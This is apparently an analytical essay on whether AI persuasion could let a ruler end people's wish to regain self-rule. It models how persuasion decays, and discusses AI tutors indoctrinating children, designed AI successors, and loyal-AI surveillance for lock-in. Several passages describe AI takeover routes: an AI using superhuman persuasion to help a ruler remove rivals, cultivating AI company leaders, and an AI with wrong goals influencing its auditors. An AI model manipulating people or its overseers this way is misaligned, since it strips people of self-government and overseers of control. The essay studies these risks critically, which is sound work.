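The following calculation is illustrative, not a result from any study. Suppose one conversation moves people 12.9 points, as in the 2026 experiments, and 40% of that shift remains a month later, roughly the share Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 with different models and issues.

One conversation produces a shift of 12.9 points, which fades to 5.2 after a month. A second conversation then raises it to 18.1, which fades to 7.2 before the third. After several months, the shift is 21.5 points just after each conversation and 8.6 just before the next. A resident of the town with the automated manager who would otherwise rate keeping the vote at 80 out of 100 would swing between about 59 and 71, so she would be less enthusiastic but still in favour of keeping it.

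More frequent conversations give much larger totals, because less fades between them.

| Conversations | Share left at the next one | Shift just before | Shift just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 40% | 8.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Weekly | 81% | 55 points | 68 points |
| Daily | 97% | over 400 points | over 400 points |

The last row is impossible because the scale stops at 100. The calculation assumes that every conversation moves someone as far as the first. That assumption has to fail at some point, but nobody knows whether it fails after two conversations or after 30.

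The constant rate of fading is wrong too. It would leave about a thousandth of a point after ten months, but 1.9 points remained at the follow-up, and slower fading helps the persuader. Suppose that 1.9 of the 12.9 points never fade, and that the other 11 fade fast enough to leave 5.2 points in total after a month. If the effects of each conversation still added up, twelve monthly conversations would produce a shift of about 38 points, about 23 of them permanent.

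The same measurements therefore fit both a persuader whose influence levels off at about 21 points and one whose influence keeps growing. Experiments with repeated conversations would distinguish the two, but there are hardly any. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people used an AI chatbot over four weeks to help them spot fake items. The chatbot consistently corrected their mistakes, and the researchers think its persuasive effect may have grown. But people became less accurate at judging new items without help as the weeks passed. Within each session, their accuracy after using the chatbot fell by 7.7 points per step, compared with 3.5 points for their accuracy before using it. The researchers suspect dependence or fatigue. Growing trust and shrinking skill are similar to what Barnes feared, but this chatbot was telling people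 the truth, which they could have confirmed elsewhere.

Other evidence suggests that a persuader would have to keep working to maintain its effect. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared a conversation with an AI tutor and a textbook passage as ways to correct misconceptions. The tutor did better at first, but two months later its results had moved close to the textbook's, which were more modest and fairly steady. The researchers conclude that the tutor's extra effect would need follow-up support to last. However, the gain in intellectual humility that Mahjabin and Baten produced showed no decay in two weeks.

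### Which part of the motive to work on

A shift of 20 points would matter most for beliefs that few people can check, such as whether they still govern themselves or could regain that power. An assistant could mention in passing that last month's consultation changed the bus routes, or that a protest in another city achieved nothing.

An assistant might also affect how willing people are to make sacrifices, because they could consult it while deciding. Someone thinking of joining a strike may well ask it what happens to strikers, and the answer could give them a reason to wait another week. No experiment has tested this kind of dissuasion.

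The value people place on self-rule is a much worse target for persuasion, and a competent persuader would probably leave the subject alone. That would suppress the wish to regain power without ending it, and only for as long as the persuasion was renewed. If 40% of the effect survived each month, a 21.5-point shift would shrink to 1.4 points after three months without renewal. A ruler relying on renewal would be vulnerable to a long breakdown, a rival's successful cyberattack, or a new version of the assistant that people disliked.

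### Why much stronger persuasion may be hard to build

Some writers think future AI systems will be far more persuasive than any tested so far. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares a superhuman persuader to an intelligent adult who convinces a child to do something that isn't in the child's interest. The comparison is reasonable for single acts. An adult can talk a child out of an ice cream this afternoon, but the child will usually want one tomorrow.

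Human evolution gives a reason to doubt that a machine could be much more persuasive than the best humans. Barnes thought our ancestors faced substantial selection for manipulating others and for resisting manipulation, so few easy improvements should remain. Other sceptics add that this makes persuasion unlike mathematics, where natural selection did little to prepare us and machines can overtake people quickly.

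The 2026 results fit a modified version of this view, because AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write at human length and speed. People may be good at resisting a clever talker but bad at resisting one who makes 37 claims in 14 minutes.

That advantage may soon run out. Each doubling of the number of claims added roughly 2.6 points, so another 13 points would take five doublings, or nearly 1,200 claims. At the pace of the 2026 conversations, a listener would need more than seven hours to hear them. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but attention is limited, and the researchers suggest that a rapid stream of claims might leave people unable to tell what matters. Bigger models seem unlikely to help much either.

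People who expect much stronger persuasion reply that nearly everyone is susceptible to somebody, whether a preacher or a salesman, so a system that could act as whichever persuader suited the listener might succeed with most people. But famous persuaders mostly worked on people who came to them. Even among visitors to the Unification Church's centres, nearly all declined to join, and there is no evidence that a different preacher would have persuaded them. Tailoring messages to the listener also added little persuasive power in the largest AI experiments.

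Training could still make AI more persuasive than it has so far. Barnes noted that developers can easily ask people what they think straight after a conversation, but that lasting changes in belief and action are harder to measure. The 2025 experiments trained AI on these immediate responses. She thought longer-term data would become easier to collect once people talked to AI regularly. A ruler with access to everyone's daily conversations could train a system on what people still believed, and did, a year later. No published experiment has tried that, so the modest gains so far are weak evidence of how well it would work.

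### Persuading people against their own interest

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, and they reject the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They also predict that AI will not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest.

This prediction matters here because giving up self-rule would be against most people's interest. The 2026 experiments barely test it. AI beat trained humans at persuasion, but changing one's rating of a housing policy requires no sacrifice, and most people don't think giving a few pence to Save the Children harms them. Google DeepMind's experiment with fictitious investments came closer to testing the prediction, but it had no human persuaders.

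A better test would give participants a vote on how to divide a shared bonus, then have AI and trained humans try to persuade them to give up that vote for all later rounds. The stakes could be small enough for the test to be ethical. If AI did far better than the humans, the result would seriously weaken the prediction. The existing experiments refute the broader claim that AI can't out-persuade experts at all, but they don't refute this prediction.

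### Rivals, censors and human helpers

A persuader with rivals has a much harder job. If several firms sell equally good systems, people who want to keep self-rule can use them too. The 2026 researchers suggest that cheap persuasion might help small charities and grassroots activists against richer opponents. In slides about *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists a free press among the foundations of democracy that societies should protect. He says protecting those foundations is also the best defence against catastrophic risks.

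A ruler would therefore want to remove rivals more than to improve the persuader. One reader replied to Barnes's essay that she had paid too much attention to exotic chatbots. He argued that AI could let one human censor do the work of hundreds or thousands, and that cheaper censorship combined with somewhat better propaganda would be dangerous even without any new kind of persuasion. The Beijing students' indifference to blocked news suggests that such censorship would not have to block everything to work.

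Slightly superhuman persuasion might be enough to put a ruler in a position to remove its rivals. Lenin and Hitler both took over large countries with human abilities, in times of crisis and after years of failure. An AI system could support many ambitious people at once and focus on those who were making progress. It might begin with the leaders of AI companies, who already tend to expect good things from their own systems. The 2026 researchers also mention a less obvious danger, that an AI system with the wrong goals could influence the people who audit it.

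This is a plausible route to power, but that doesn't mean anyone could end other people's wish to regain it. Dictators won over many people and frightened or killed many others, yet their subjects often went on wanting something else, as the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe showed. Winning power may require persuading a few hundred well-placed people for a few years, while ending the wish to regain it would require persuading nearly everyone for good.

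### Children and designed successors

Children might be easier to persuade than adults, since they have fewer settled beliefs to defend. Existing groups that try to raise children in a complete way of life have mixed records, and the more successful ones rely heavily on closed social ties. AI tutors could give each child individual attention and remove teachers who disagree. In Barnes's pessimistic ten-year scenario, authoritarian states run years-long studies to find which tutoring methods make pupils less likely to protest. In her central scenario, AI tutors indoctrinate children only a little better than existing schools do.

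Parents could also use the tutors. Barnes cites 2016 surveys in which about a quarter of people in Britain and 40% in America said they would be unhappy if their child married a supporter of the opposing party. Parents who care that much would presumably choose tutors that taught their own values, including self-rule if they valued it. To prevent this, a ruler would have to take the choice away from parents, who would notice.

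If a ruler could persuade each generation directly, failures would not build up as they do when parents pass values on to children. A method that failed with 1% of children would leave 1% of every generation unpersuaded, not a growing share. But each new generation would still include that 1%, and the ruler would have to keep using the method.

Designing new beings would avoid the need for persuasion. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* predicts that most of the beings people create will probably be AI systems whose preferences their makers can choose. If such systems counted as members of society and outnumbered humans a thousand to one, nearly all members of society could have no wish for a change of ruler even if every human still had one. This would not count as engineering human desires, since no human's desires would have changed.

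The same work raises the possibility that people could one day modify their own minds, so that a zealot might choose unshakeable certainty in his religion. This would take technology that goes beyond persuasion, but a persuader could get people to consent to it. If the decision were irreversible, the persuader would not have to keep persuading them. It could wait until someone was most content and then suggest making that contentment permanent.

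### The people who remain unmoved

Persuading 99.9% of the world's eight billion people would leave eight million unpersuaded, more than the population of Norway. No persuader in any experiment has come near that rate, and the best AI models won over only about half of a proposal's opponents.

Repeated conversations could in principle persuade everyone. If the whole world began opposed and each conversation won over half of the remaining opponents, about eight million people would still be opposed after ten conversations, and about one after 33. But someone who has resisted nine conversations probably has less than a 50% chance of being persuaded by the tenth. If just 1% of people could not be persuaded, 80 million would remain opposed however long the persuader continued.

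*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that some people are harder to persuade than others, so an AI system that approaches the wrong person may reveal part of its plan, although it might find ways to reduce this risk. Human conspirators have the same problem.

Eight million holdouts would not necessarily be a threat. Spread evenly, they would amount to ten in a town of 10,000, and a ruler who controlled communications could make it hard for them to find one another. Ten dissidents among sincerely content neighbours could not set off anything like the protests in Leipzig, which drew on years of hidden dislike. A persuader who had really changed the other 99.9% of people would therefore have little to fear from an uprising, but would have a great deal to fear if their wish to regain power had merely been suppressed, because the holdouts would only need to remind them of it.

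### Whether a ruler would need to bother

In *AGI and Lock-in*, published by Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe two ways in which people inside a state have overthrown it. In some cases, soldiers or officials the state relied on turned against it or stood aside. In others, the rebels were strong enough to defeat loyal forces. If loyal AI systems did all the essential work, the state would no longer depend on people who could refuse to cooperate. If the ruler also had overwhelming economic and military power, no rebellion could succeed, whatever the population wanted.

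They consider assigning an AI system to watch each person constantly. They estimate that renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every decade, and they think far less surveillance would probably be enough. A ruler would mainly need to stop people from acquiring weapons powerful enough to threaten it or from escaping into space.

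Authoritarian governments today try to limit which ideas spread. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a ruler backed by loyal AI systems would have little or no reason to, because people with dangerous ideas couldn't act on them. They allow for some exceptions, such as censoring arguments that might undermine the AI systems' own loyalty.

All this applies to a ruler that already has complete dominance. Before then, it would still depend on soldiers, engineers and voters, so persuasion would be useful even if its effects did not last. If a majority could be persuaded for one day to hand permanent control to a system they could not remove, regretting it later would not help them. A shift of 20 points that faded within months could be enough. The danger is therefore greater than the evidence on lasting desires would suggest, and the obvious protection is to make such decisions slow and reversible,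 so that the effect has time to fade.

Ending the wish to regain power would therefore matter mainly under a ruler bound to respect people's choices. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let the population change the system by voting. If residents could vote out the automated manager, it would need the support of a majority rather than 99.9% of people, but it would have to win that majority at every vote for as long as it ruled, among voters free to hear from others.

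It is unclear whether such a town would be locked in. Ord's definition of lock-in requires that key features of a civilisation be almost impossible to change, which depends on who has the ability to change them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman find this hard to apply to beings that someone created to dislike certain changes. Residents shaped from birth to want the manager could vote it out tomorrow but never will. One could say that they can change the system but choose not to, or that whoever shaped their choices took away that ability.

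Their definition avoids the puzzle by using probability. A feature becomes locked in when its long-run outcome was notably uncertain and most of that uncertainty has gone. By this standard, a town that never votes the manager out is locked in, even if its residents could do so in principle. They admit that the definition has the drawback of treating rash and carefully considered decisions alike. A town that freely kept the manager after a century of debate would count as just as locked in as one whose residents had been talked out of wanting anything else.
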